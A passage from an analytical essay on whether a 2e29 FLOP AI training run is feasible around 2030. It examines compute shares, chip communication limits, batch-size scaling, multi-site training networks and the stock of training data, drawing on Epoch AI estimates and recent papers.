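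In Epoch's illustration, two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, expects an even faster change, with Anthropic and OpenAI controlling most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and newer chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The forecast in AI 2027 is more cautious, putting the largest two or three developers at 15 to 20 percent of the world's compute in December 2027.

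The worked example's assumption that the leading developer has 20 percent of the world's compute therefore looks reasonable for 2030, and may be too low. If the developer had 30 percent and divided it in the same way, the run would get 7.5 percent of the world's compute and would need a world stock of about 210 million H100e. If the developer also used two thirds of its compute for research, as Anthropic does, the run's share would rise to 10 percent and a stock of 160 million would be enough, slightly less than the slow projection.

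Whether slow growth and a small share are likely to occur together depends on why growth is slow. If memory or packaging runs short while demand stays strong, the richest developers can outbid others, and their larger shares should partly make up for the smaller stock of chips. If demand for AI falls, the leading developers will have less money to rent chips. They would need fewer chips to serve customers, and renting would probably be cheaper, but they would also find it harder to justify putting so much of their compute into one model. A fall in demand is therefore more dangerous to the run than a parts shortage that slows chip production by the same amount.

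## Whether the chips can exchange data fast enough

A developer with 16 million H100e must still get them to train one model together. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, because each layer of the model uses the previous layer's output, and each parameter update depends on the whole batch. Even a short message takes some time to arrive (latency), and a link can carry only so much data per second (bandwidth). Latency sets an absolute limit on the size of a run. Too little bandwidth leaves chips idle, so the developer needs more of them.

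In 2024, Epoch AI considered four limits on the growth of training runs and judged that latency would be the last to take effect. A few months later, one of its researchers co-wrote a paper which found that moving data could start to waste computing power at 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the target.

### How developers divide a run among chips

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. In each layer, one matrix holds parameters and another holds the data for the tokens in the batch. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to spread this work over many chips.

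| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | What they exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Proposed changes to every parameter, once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's intermediate results, wherever one chip's layers end and the next chip's begin |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of the parameter matrix within a layer | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
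| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", alternative blocks of parameters within a layer | Each token's intermediate results, on the way to and from its expert |

The last method works only for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through just a few of the experts in each layer.

With data parallelism, each copy of the model has to receive about two numbers per parameter in every step. That amount doesn't depend on the batch size, so larger batches reduce the data exchanged per token. Tensor parallelism requires far more frequent communication, so developers have mostly kept it inside a single server, where the chips are connected by especially fast links such as Nvidia's NVLink.

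Pipeline parallelism needs little communication but can leave chips idle. The chips with the last layers have nothing to do until the first tokens reach them, and the chips with the first layers have to wait for the results to come back. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting the batch into smaller pieces, called microbatches, and feeding them in one after another. With P stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is:

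(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With eight pipeline stages and 32 microbatches, chips are idle 18 percent of the time. A newer schedule removes nearly all of this idle time by postponing the part of the backward pass that no other chip is waiting for. It needs about twice as many microbatches as stages.

Large runs combine several methods. Falcon's developers trained the 180-billion-parameter model using 64 copies, dividing each copy into 8 pipeline stages and splitting each stage across 8 chips with tensor parallelism, for a total of 4,096 chips. Combining methods limits communication because the number of chips is the product of these three numbers, while the communication each method requires depends mainly on its own number. In a simplified case that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph work out, the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the copies, double the stages and quadruple the chips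 per stage.

### The latency wall

Some parts of training have to happen in sequence. A step can't begin until the previous one has updated the parameters, and within a step the data must pass through every layer, forwards and then backwards. More chips can't shorten this sequence, so the run has to satisfy:

number of steps × number of layers × delay per layer ≤ length of the run

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the batch size. A compute-optimal run of 2e29 FLOP trains a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run takes 13.7 million steps. To finish in six months, or 15.8 million seconds, each step can last up to 1.2 seconds. With batches of 4 million tokens, there are 205 million steps and only 0.08 seconds for each.

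For the number of layers, Epoch AI used a rule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived from the models in DeepMind's Chinchilla study:

layers ≈ 0.088 × parameters^0.27

A model with 41 trillion parameters would have about 417 layers.

The delay per layer depends on how many chips share each multiplication. A chip takes at least 4.5 microseconds to start and finish even a very small multiplication, as measured on Nvidia's A100. Combining the results within one server of eight chips brings the total to about 14 microseconds. If the chips sit in 16 different servers, it is about 50. Epoch counts four multiplications per layer in each direction, or eight in all, so the delay is about 0.4 milliseconds per layer. The shortest possible step is then:

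417 layers × 0.4 milliseconds ≈ 0.17 seconds

To finish in six months, the run needs batches of at least about 9 million tokens. Batches of 60 million tokens would allow seven times as long for each step as it needs. With 4-million-token batches, each step would have less than half the time it needs, so the run would take about 13 months.

Developers have used batches of both sizes. GPT-3 and Falcon had batches of about 4 million tokens. Outsiders believe GPT-4's batches reached 60 million tokens, which is why Epoch chose that figure. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million. A developer that can use batches of this size will not hit the latency wall at 2e29 FLOP. By the same calculation, a six-month run with a larger model could reach about 4e30 FLOP, 20 times the target.

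The delay of 0.4 milliseconds is probably too high for this run, because Epoch calculated it for a cluster of 300 million H100s. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers that must combine their results. Halving that number saves about 10 microseconds per multiplication, or 80 microseconds per layer. If every multiplication stayed within one server, the delay would be about 0.11 milliseconds per layer, and even 4-million-token batches would fit.

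The number of layers is less certain. The rule describes what DeepMind did, but DeepMind didn't test whether it was the best choice. Other researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of quality, which suggests that models could have fewer layers than the rule implies. Halving the number of layers would halve the shortest possible time for a training step.

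Better hardware is unlikely to help as much. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares Nvidia's chips since 2017 and finds that latency has improved less than the other relevant properties. The article puts the latency wall at about 2e31 FLOP for a three-month run. It assumes batches of 4 million tokens, much smaller than in Epoch's main report, but also a much shorter delay of 0.036 milliseconds per layer. Both estimates put the wall far above 2e29 FLOP.

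### Why a run could lose efficiency at 2e28 FLOP

A training run can be possible but still use its chips inefficiently. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on clusters of H100s. For each size of run, their program compared ways of dividing the work among the chips and picked the fastest. Utilisation stayed high for runs up to about 2e28 FLOP, but for larger runs it fell below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain on its own.

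This happens because chips do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch the numbers to work on. An H100 can do 2e15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, but it can read only 3.35e12 bytes a second from its memory. The difference matters less for large matrices, because the arithmetic in a multiplication grows with the cube of the matrix's side, while the data grows only with the square. When the matrices are smaller than about 900 by 900, reading the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Links between servers are slower than memory, so the pieces have to be larger still when chips in different servers share a multiplication.

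Larger training runs split the work into smaller pieces. Suppose a developer increases compute 100-fold and follows the Chinchilla rule. The model then has 10 times as many parameters and trains on 10 times as many tokens. To finish in the same time, the developer needs 100 times as many chips. But if the batch size stays the same, each step contains only 10 times as much work, so each chip does a tenth as much per step. At some point the pieces become too small to keep the chips fully used.

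Faster chips can lower the limit if their memory and network don't improve as much as their arithmetic. In the simulations, the limit was 3e27 FLOP for the V100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2017, and 3e28 for its successor, the A100, but only 2e28 for the H100. An H100 server does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as an A100 server, but its network is only 2 times as fast and its memory 2.2 times as fast. According to the paper's formulas, doubling a server's arithmetic speed without improving its memory or network would cut the limit to a sixteenth of its previous value, while doubling the speed of all three would quadruple it.

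The simulations are also optimistic in assuming that chips never fail and that a mixture-of-experts model always divides its tokens evenly between the experts. With millions of chips, some will fail every day. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect these failures to be difficult but manageable.

This is a serious objection to the 2024 claim, because the target is ten times the limit. Part of the difference comes from the length of the run. In the paper's formulas, the limit rises with the square of the time available, since a longer run needs fewer chips and each chip does a larger share of the work. If the limit is 2e28 FLOP for three months, it is about 8e28 for six months and 1.8e29 for nine. A 2e29 FLOP run lasting the standard six months would still exceed the six-month limit by a factor of 2.5.

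A run that exceeds the limit can still go ahead, but each additional chip speeds it up by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilisation typically falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A six-month run of 2e29 FLOP would then need roughly 15 to 25 percent more chips, or 18 to 20 million H100e instead of 16 million. A three-month run would need 50 to 80 percent more than the 32 million required at normal efficiency. Even the smaller increase for the six-month run matters, because a developer that can give the run 5 percent of the world's stock has only just enough chips under the central projection for supply.

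### Larger groups of fast-linked chips

The limit of 2e28 applies to servers with eight chips each, connected by a slower network called InfiniBand. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated the simulation with better connections:

| Cluster of H100s | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| Servers of eight chips, connected by InfiniBand | 2e28 FLOP |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 FLOP |
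| All chips linked at NVLink speed | 4e29 FLOP |
| All chips linked at NVLink speed, with all delays cut to a tenth | 5e31 FLOP |

These figures are for dense models. If every chip had links as fast as those inside a server, a developer could train with 4e29 FLOP in three months at good efficiency, which is twice the target in half the standard time. Connecting millions of chips that way is hypothetical, but a developer wouldn't need links that fast. Nvidia has already sold a version of its H100 SuperPOD cluster with 4.5 times as much bandwidth between servers. The paper's formulas suggest that with those connections, bandwidth would no longer limit the run. Latency would reduce efficiency only at about 3e30 FLOP.

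Nvidia has since moved in this direction with its standard products. A GB200 rack links 72 chips with NVLink, nine times as many as each server in the simulation, so more of the heaviest traffic can stay on fast links. How much this raises the limit depends on whether the connections between racks improve as fast as the chips do, which did not happen between the A100 and the H100.

### How large the batches can be

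Batch size has an even larger effect. A larger batch gives each chip more work per step and reduces the number of steps. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, the limit grows with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Their basic calculation uses a batch of 4 million tokens and 100 layers. By the same formula, the 417-layer model in the six-month run needs batches of about 26 million tokens to reach 2e29 FLOP efficiently. Latency leads to nearly the same batch size, because a schedule that keeps the chips busy takes about three times as long per step as the fastest possible schedule.

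DeepSeek-V3's largest batches were more than twice that size. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the comparison with a dense model isn't exact. But the simulated limit for sparse models on H100s is somewhat higher, at 7e28 FLOP for a three-month run.

Batches can't grow forever, though. The chips use each batch to estimate which way to shift the parameters, and a small batch gives a noisy estimate. Adding tokens reduces the noise and allows larger, more reliable steps. Once the estimate is good enough, further tokens add little. The critical batch size marks roughly where this happens. Researchers describe the cost of a large batch with this formula:

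tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

A model trained at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given quality, while one trained at a tenth of that size needs 10 percent more than the minimum.

How fast the critical batch size grows for larger runs therefore matters a great deal. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called this a crucial question that had received little attention. They assumed that the critical batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, based on the theoretical argument that a model with fewer errors left needs more data to learn to correct them. Under this assumption, batches grow about as fast as the number of layers, and the two effects cancel out.

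Two groups have since measured the critical batch size. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted how many steps each needed to reach the same quality with different batch sizes. The critical batch size hardly changed when they enlarged the model but kept the data fixed, and it grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens when they trained the same size of model on more data. That is faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. When Epoch AI put this result into the simulation, the point where three-month runs lose efficiency moved from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP, 15 times the target.

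Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, reached a very similar result with about 400 models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. They used different data and a different training recipe, and they adjusted the training settings more thoroughly for each batch size. Their formula for the critical batch size, in tokens, is:

critical batch size ≈ 2,048 × 0.0471 × tokens^0.462

The exponent is nearly the same as the 0.47 that Zhang and colleagues found. For a run on 820 trillion tokens, Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 750 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives only about 200 million, but they define the critical batch size as the point where a model needs 20 percent more data, rather than twice as much, as Bergsma and colleagues do. By the stricter definition, Bergsma and colleagues' figure would be 150 million, which is fairly close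 to Zhang and colleagues' figure.

By Bergsma and colleagues' formula, the run would need about 8 percent more data than the minimum with 60-million-token batches, and about 3.5 percent more with 26-million-token batches. The model would therefore be slightly worse for the same compute, but the run would still count as 2e29 FLOP.

The weakness of both studies is how far their results must be extrapolated. The largest dataset that Bergsma and colleagues used had 549 billion tokens, about 1/1,500 of what the run needs, and the 41-trillion-parameter model would be more than 10,000 times as large as their largest. There is some evidence for the formula from outside their experiments. For BERT, an older model trained on 85 billion tokens, it predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. Years earlier, researchers training BERT with very large batches had found no further speedup when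 they increased the batch size from about 8 million tokens to 17 million.

The run could also tolerate a large error in the forecast. It needs batches of 26 million tokens, about 3 or 4 percent of the predicted critical size, and developers have already trained large models with larger batches. Even if the formula overestimates the critical size by a factor of ten, the run would need only about a third more data. This makes the argument from batch size the most convincing reply to the objection.

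Developers can also check the critical batch size without training a whole model repeatedly. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a method that starts from a partly trained model, continues training briefly with several batch sizes, and picks the largest that doesn't harm training. The results followed the same trend across model sizes, so tests on small models could guide a large run. A developer could also start with smaller batches and increase them during training, as DeepSeek did, because the largest usable batch grows as the model improves. Most of the training would still use the full batch size.

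Choosing a different optimizer, the rule that turns each batch's results into parameter changes, can raise the limit further. All the measurements above used Adam or its close relative AdamW, long the standard choice. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that a newer optimizer, Muon, still works well at batch sizes where AdamW becomes wasteful or unstable. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), developers have already used Muon to train the large models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

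Other optimizers may do better still with very large batches. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) compares five of them, with separate tuning for every batch size. SOAP performed best with smaller batches, and Shampoo with the largest one tested. Each run used only 1.7 billion tokens, so it is hard to say which optimizer would be best for a run with half a million times as many. In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph noted that methods like Shampoo could greatly increase the critical batch size, but they were unsure whether such methods would ever be practical for the largest models.

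### Training one model at several sites

The run needs around 8 GW, and a developer may not find that much power in one place. The chips would then have to exchange data over hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI designed its 10 GW example, with data centers at 23 sites, to show that a large training run does not need a single, continuous cluster, contrary to what many people in the field believe.

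The design uses data parallelism between sites. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing power. The more demanding kinds of communication stay within a site. Once per step, the sites add up their proposed changes to the parameters by passing data in both directions around a 4,800 km ring of fibre-optic cable.

Epoch wanted these exchanges to add no more than 5 percent to the length of the run. The example model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch used Bergsma and colleagues' formula to set the batch size at 1.1 billion tokens. The 100-day run then has 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each, so the exchange can add roughly a quarter of a second to each step.

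Light takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, so a trip around the ring takes 24 milliseconds. Equipment along the way adds very little. Most of the time goes into sending the data itself. At 16 bits per parameter, the changes to a 72-trillion-parameter model come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 1e15 bits), and neighbouring sites have to send each other about that much in every step. With links of 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes:

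1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second + 24 milliseconds ≈ 220 milliseconds

That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, but the technology is ordinary. Each link would need about 120 pairs of fibres, and a single cable can hold 144. The servers at even the smallest site, with 300 MW, would have more than enough network ports for two such links.

The network would also be cheap, adding less than 0.2 percent to the cost of the data centers and chips. Epoch estimates that laying the cable would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, or $410 million in total. The data centers would cost around $90 billion and the racks of chips about $150 billion.

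This example has a quarter of the compute of the target run and very large batches. For a dense model with 41 trillion parameters, the same network would need about 133 milliseconds per exchange. How much this slows the six-month run depends on the batch size:

| Batch size | Time per step | Time added by the exchange, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million tokens | 1.2 seconds | 12% |
| 150 million tokens | 2.9 seconds | 5% |
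| 750 million tokens | 14.5 seconds | 1% |

The last column assumes that all the chips stop during the exchange. In practice, they can start sending the changes for the last layers while still working on the earlier ones, so the real delay would be shorter. A developer that had to use 60-million-token batches could also install more fibre. Tripling the capacity to about 19 petabits per second would cut the delay to 5 percent, and at Epoch's prices the network would cost only around $750 million.

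The sites that developers are building are farther apart than those in the example. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km ring connecting all the main US data center regions. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to go around it, 31 milliseconds longer than in the smaller ring. With 150-million-token batches, this would make the run about 1 percent longer. Distance is therefore a minor problem, provided the links have enough capacity. Epoch expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second to be achievable by 2030, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP.

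An ordinary internet connection would be too slow to link the sites. Epoch calculates that in one second, a business connection of 10 gigabits per second could exchange the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters. The developer needs its own fibre between the sites and has to arrange it well before the run begins.

Data parallelism between sites might also help a developer that owns several types of chip. The sites exchange only the changes to the parameters, and a slower site can take a smaller part of each batch. In principle, one site could use Nvidia chips and another Google's TPUs. Making sure that the different hardware and software produced compatible results would take considerable engineering work.

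### What developers have done so far

Google has trained at least two generations of its Gemini models in more than one building. It reported using multiple data centers for Gemini Ultra, the largest first-generation model, but didn't disclose how far apart they were. For Gemini 2.5, it used data parallelism across nearby buildings. Epoch AI estimates that this run used 2 to 20 groups of 8,960 chips, probably in two to four buildings, and drew 20 to 200 MW. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method over a longer distance, training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

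These examples show that the method works at a much smaller scale. An 8 GW run would draw at least 40 times as much power as the Gemini 2.5 run, and its model would have about 120 times as many parameters as Nvidia's. The calculations above suggest that nothing fundamental changes at the larger scale, though they can't show how often such a network would fail.

Microsoft is building a dedicated network between its large AI data centers, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, so that it can train models across several regions.

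The sites could also exchange data less often, by training separately for many steps and then combining their results. If they did so every 100 steps, Epoch's example would need only about 60 terabits per second between neighbours, slightly more than one current high-end switch can handle. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can reduce how much the combined model learns from the same data. Researchers are also working on ways to compress the changes before sending them. Epoch thinks such methods could allow developers to train large models over the ordinary internet, but doubts they will do this for the largest runs. A developer that can afford hundreds of billions of dollars for chips can also afford the fibre, and has little reason to accept a worse model to save money on it.

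### Why developers still prefer one campus

Even with cheap fibre, a single campus is easier to run than several distant sites. Every long-distance link can fail, and if the sites have to exchange results after each step, one broken link can hold up the whole cluster. The developer also has to coordinate the sites' schedules and save the model's state in several places. Construction is harder too, because each site has its own permits, regulators and local shortages of skilled workers. A cable that crosses several states needs permits in all of them.

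A single campus also lets a developer choose from more training methods, since any method that works across several sites also works at one. If researchers found a better method that required much more communication, a developer with scattered sites might be unable to use it. For these reasons, Epoch expects developers to build the largest sites they can and to spread a run across several only when they can't get enough power otherwise. It expects them to spread clusters above 10 GW across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

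The 8 GW run falls just below that level, but no campus now under construction comes close to 8 GW. Unless a much larger one is built soon, the developer will probably need three or four campuses the size of Microsoft's Fairwater. Epoch's design has 23 sites, so using three or four would leave far fewer links to build and fewer that could fail.

Reinforcement learning could make this easier. Chips that generate attempts at a task don't have to exchange data after each step. They only need an updated copy of the model from time to time, and they send back text, which takes up very little bandwidth. If the developer generated ten attempts for every one used in training, generation would account for 77 percent of the operations. If it also took 77 percent of the power, only about 1.8 GW of the 8 GW would go to chips that have to stay closely synchronised. One large campus could supply that,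 and the developer could generate the attempts wherever else it had chips.

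## Whether there will be enough training data

A shortage of data can't prevent a 2e29 FLOP training run in the way that a shortage of chips or electricity can, because a developer can use the same text hundreds of times to reach that total. But a data shortage can make the run pointless, because after enough repetition the model stops improving and may even get worse.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run that could use its compute efficiently with the data available in 2030 would be between 6e28 and 2e32 FLOP. A lack of data would not prevent a larger run, but the run would waste compute, and no developer will spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computation that doesn't improve the model.

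### The need and the stock of text

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a 2e29 FLOP run would require about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch estimates that the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, contains about 500 trillion tokens of text after duplicates are removed. That would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters using 7.5e28 FLOP, which Epoch rounds to 8e28. The 2e29 FLOP run would require 2.7 times as much compute but only 1.6 times as much data, because the model would also be larger.

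The estimate of 500 trillion comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper they later updated with 2024 figures. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Allowing for uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty is about the number of web pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Epoch's own range for text is 100 to 3,000 trillion tokens. The low end covers only collections that already exist, such as the public archive Common Crawl, and the high end includes private data.

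Much of this text is too poor to use. Villalobos and colleagues expected filtering to leave only 10 to 40 percent of it. Epoch divided the stock by five to account for quality, then multiplied it by five because developers can repeat what remains. The 500 trillion tokens therefore represent about 100 trillion good tokens, each used five times. Epoch also expected the stock to grow about 7 percent a year, or 50 percent by the end of the decade. On these assumptions, a developer would have about 150 trillion good tokens in 2030 and would need to train on them about 5.5 times.

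Developers used far less than that in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) reports that Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, two openly available models, were trained on datasets of 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI finds that datasets for leading language models have grown 2.7x a year. At that rate, a 40-trillion-token dataset would reach 820 trillion in about three years.

### Why sparse models need more data

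The figure of 820 trillion tokens depends on the Chinchilla rule, which describes dense models. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count in the compute formula. Each token therefore takes much less compute than in a dense model of the same total size, so the most efficient use of a given amount of compute involves more tokens.

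Nesov argues that this brings the data limit much closer. He cites a January 2025 study that found the most efficient number of tokens per active parameter is about three times a dense model's when one parameter in eight is active, and six times when one in 32 is. He applies these multipliers to the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta measured for Llama 3.1, instead of Chinchilla's 20.

In its 2025 example of a 10 GW run, Epoch AI assumed a sparse model with 500 tokens per active parameter, in line with recent open models, which have used up to 480. The number of tokens a run needs grows with the square root of this ratio.

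| Tokens per active parameter | Basis | Tokens needed for 2e29 FLOP | Largest run on 500 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Chinchilla rule | 820 trillion | 7.5e28 FLOP |
| 40 | Meta's measurement for Llama 3.1 | 1,150 trillion | 3.8e28 FLOP |
| 120 | Nesov, one parameter in 8 active | 2,000 trillion | 1.3e28 FLOP |
| 240 | Nesov, one parameter in 32 active | 2,800 trillion | 6.3e27 FLOP |
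| 500 | Epoch's 2025 example | 4,100 trillion | 3e27 FLOP |

With 500 tokens per active parameter, the whole indexed web would support only about six times the compute of Grok 4.

However, developers use these high ratios of tokens to parameters when data is plentiful. Epoch's ratio of 500 is deliberately above the most efficient level for training, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to serve. Nesov's ratios save compute by using more data. A developer with plenty of compute but too little data could instead make the model larger or less sparse and train it on fewer tokens. With 500 trillion tokens, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a dense model with 67 trillion parameters, at 7.5 tokens per parameter.

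Making the model larger than is efficient for the available data wastes little training compute. Epoch AI calculated that if the Chinchilla formula holds, a developer might scale a model up to 3,000 times past the efficient point before its improvement slowed to a tenth of the normal rate. The 2e29 FLOP run would be less than three times past that point. The larger model would, however, be more expensive to serve.

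### Repeating the data

The most important question about data is how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the standard answer, which comes from a 2023 study. Training for about four epochs, or passes through the data, does almost no harm compared with using fresh data. The gains from repetition continue until about 16 epochs and end at 40.

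Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, with between 5 and 300 training tokens per parameter. They compared every run on repeated data with models of the same size that had seen only fresh data. In the second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of the repeated tokens then fell to half that of fresh ones after a number of epochs that depended on the length of training:

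epochs at half value ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula implies that repeated tokens keep half their value for 5.5 epochs, which is how many the 2030 run would need with 150 trillion good tokens. The model would train on 820 trillion tokens but learn about as much as it would from 490 trillion fresh ones. For a sparse model trained at 240 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens keep half their value for about 10 epochs, so it would need about 280 trillion good tokens. That is close to the most that Villalobos and colleagues' quality filter would leave in 2030.

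The order in which data is repeated also affects prediction error. By Chai and Xiong's formula, training for five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter increases the error by about 0.02 bits per byte compared with fresh data. When Chai and Xiong repeated each part of the data several times in a row before moving on, the error rose by as much as 0.46.

Is there a point where more compute stops helping altogether? Chai and Xiong's formula predicts one. With 500 million unique tokens, the best model they could expect had 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs of training. With a billion tokens, it had 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Beyond that, a larger model or more epochs made the predictions worse. In both cases, the largest useful run is roughly:

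10 × (unique tokens)²

If that held at the frontier, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 140 trillion unique tokens, slightly fewer than Epoch's assumptions imply for 2030.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and found that each additional pass through the data did more damage than the last. Larger models also suffered more from repetition. Even so, their formula recommends spending extra compute on a larger model that reads the data fewer times. They tested this by training the models that different formulas recommended for a dataset of 500 million unique tokens.

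| Formula used to plan the run | Plan at 1e19 FLOP | Perplexity | Plan at 2e19 FLOP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as fresh data | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs | 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs | 20.44 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs | 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs | 17.73 |

Doubling the compute made the model worse under one plan and better under the other. Under the better plan, the model was still improving at about eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong's formula predicts that gains end for this amount of data. A 2e29 FLOP run scaled up in the same proportions would need only about 50 trillion unique tokens, less than even the strictest filter would leave in 2030. But the model would have around 220 trillion parameters and would be very expensive to serve.

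Both calculations extrapolate from datasets at least 50,000 times smaller than the one the run would use, so they are weak evidence. One commenter on Nesov's essay suggested that very large datasets might stop being useful after fewer repetitions, because they already contain many explanations of the same facts in different words. Nobody in the discussion knew of an experiment that had tested this.

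Other recent work has made repetition more effective:

- Lovelace and colleagues found that a much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, reduced the damage from repetition by about 70 percent.
- Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly masked parts of the text during training. They estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much unique data.
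- Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, ran 500 experiments with models that kept some of their parameters at zero and regularly changed which ones. With half the parameters at zero, the most that repetition could achieve rose from 5.4 to 7.9 times the unique data. This method differs from mixtures of experts, so the result may not apply to them.
- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports matching a standard recipe with 5.17 times less data, in tests on 200 million tokens. Part of the gain came from combining several separately trained models, which would count as several runs.

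These experiments were all far smaller than frontier training runs, but they suggest that developers had made little effort to use data efficiently while it was plentiful.

### Images, video and private data

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the internet held around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. To compare these with text, it had to decide how many text tokens an image or a second of video is worth, and settled on 22. The figure comes from a system that describes an image with 32 tokens. That system chooses each token from a dictionary of 2,048 entries, compared with about 65,000 for a typical text model, so each token carries 11 bits of information instead of 16:

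32 × 11 ÷ 16 = 22 text tokens

At that rate, images and video add about 440 trillion tokens. Web text brings the total to 940 trillion, enough for a run of about 2.7e29 FLOP.

But Epoch considered anything from 2 to 290 tokens per image or second of video plausible, and called the range an extremely rough guess. The low value comes from a study of tiny images, which found that seeing one added about as much information as two or three words. The high value comes from a system that uses 256 tokens per image and a larger dictionary. With 500 trillion tokens of text, the largest efficient run is about 9e28 FLOP at the low value, where images and video add 40 trillion tokens. At the high value, they add 5,800 trillion, and the largest efficient run is 1.2e31 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP needs at least 16 tokens from each image or second of video.

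Villalobos and colleagues had earlier estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens of image data and 1,350 trillion of video data, together almost four times Epoch's later total. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that other media might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more.

These counts don't measure how much a model learns from a picture. Epoch AI found too little research to conclude that training on images improves a model's language abilities. If it doesn't, developers will still want models that understand pictures, but they may not want most of the data to be visual. The models Epoch looked at in 2024 used 10 to 40 percent image data. At 40 percent, developers could add 333 trillion tokens of images to 500 trillion tokens of text, for a total of 833 trillion. That is just enough for the run, so they would not need a larger share of images than some developers had already used.

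Other public sources are smaller. Epoch estimated non-redundant audio at 50 to 100 trillion tokens and biological data, such as protein and gene sequences, at tens of trillions.

Private text is a much larger source. Villalobos and colleagues estimated, from the amount that people upload each year, that the whole web, including pages that search engines can't reach, holds 1,900 to 5,200 trillion tokens. A supply of 3,000 trillion would support a dense run of 2.7e30 FLOP. But this text is split among many companies, and much of it is personal messages. A developer that owns a social network could use some of that network's text, within the limits of privacy law and its promises to users, but no developer could use all the private text on the web.

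Epoch expected copyright to affect the supply of books and reputable news more than the total amount of text, because individual writers rarely sue and large publishers often sell licences.

### Why Epoch's range is so wide

Epoch's final estimate for 2030 was 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion (20,000 trillion) tokens, a 50-fold range. Under the Chinchilla rule, compute grows with the square of the data, so this becomes a 2,500-fold range in FLOP. Epoch's published range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP is slightly wider because it was calculated from unrounded inputs.

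The range in tokens is wide because Epoch multiplied several uncertain numbers. To illustrate the high end, it took 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, which makes 6 quadrillion. It then assumed that the stock doubles by 2030, that filtering removes 80 percent, and that the model reads the rest 10 times:

6 quadrillion × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

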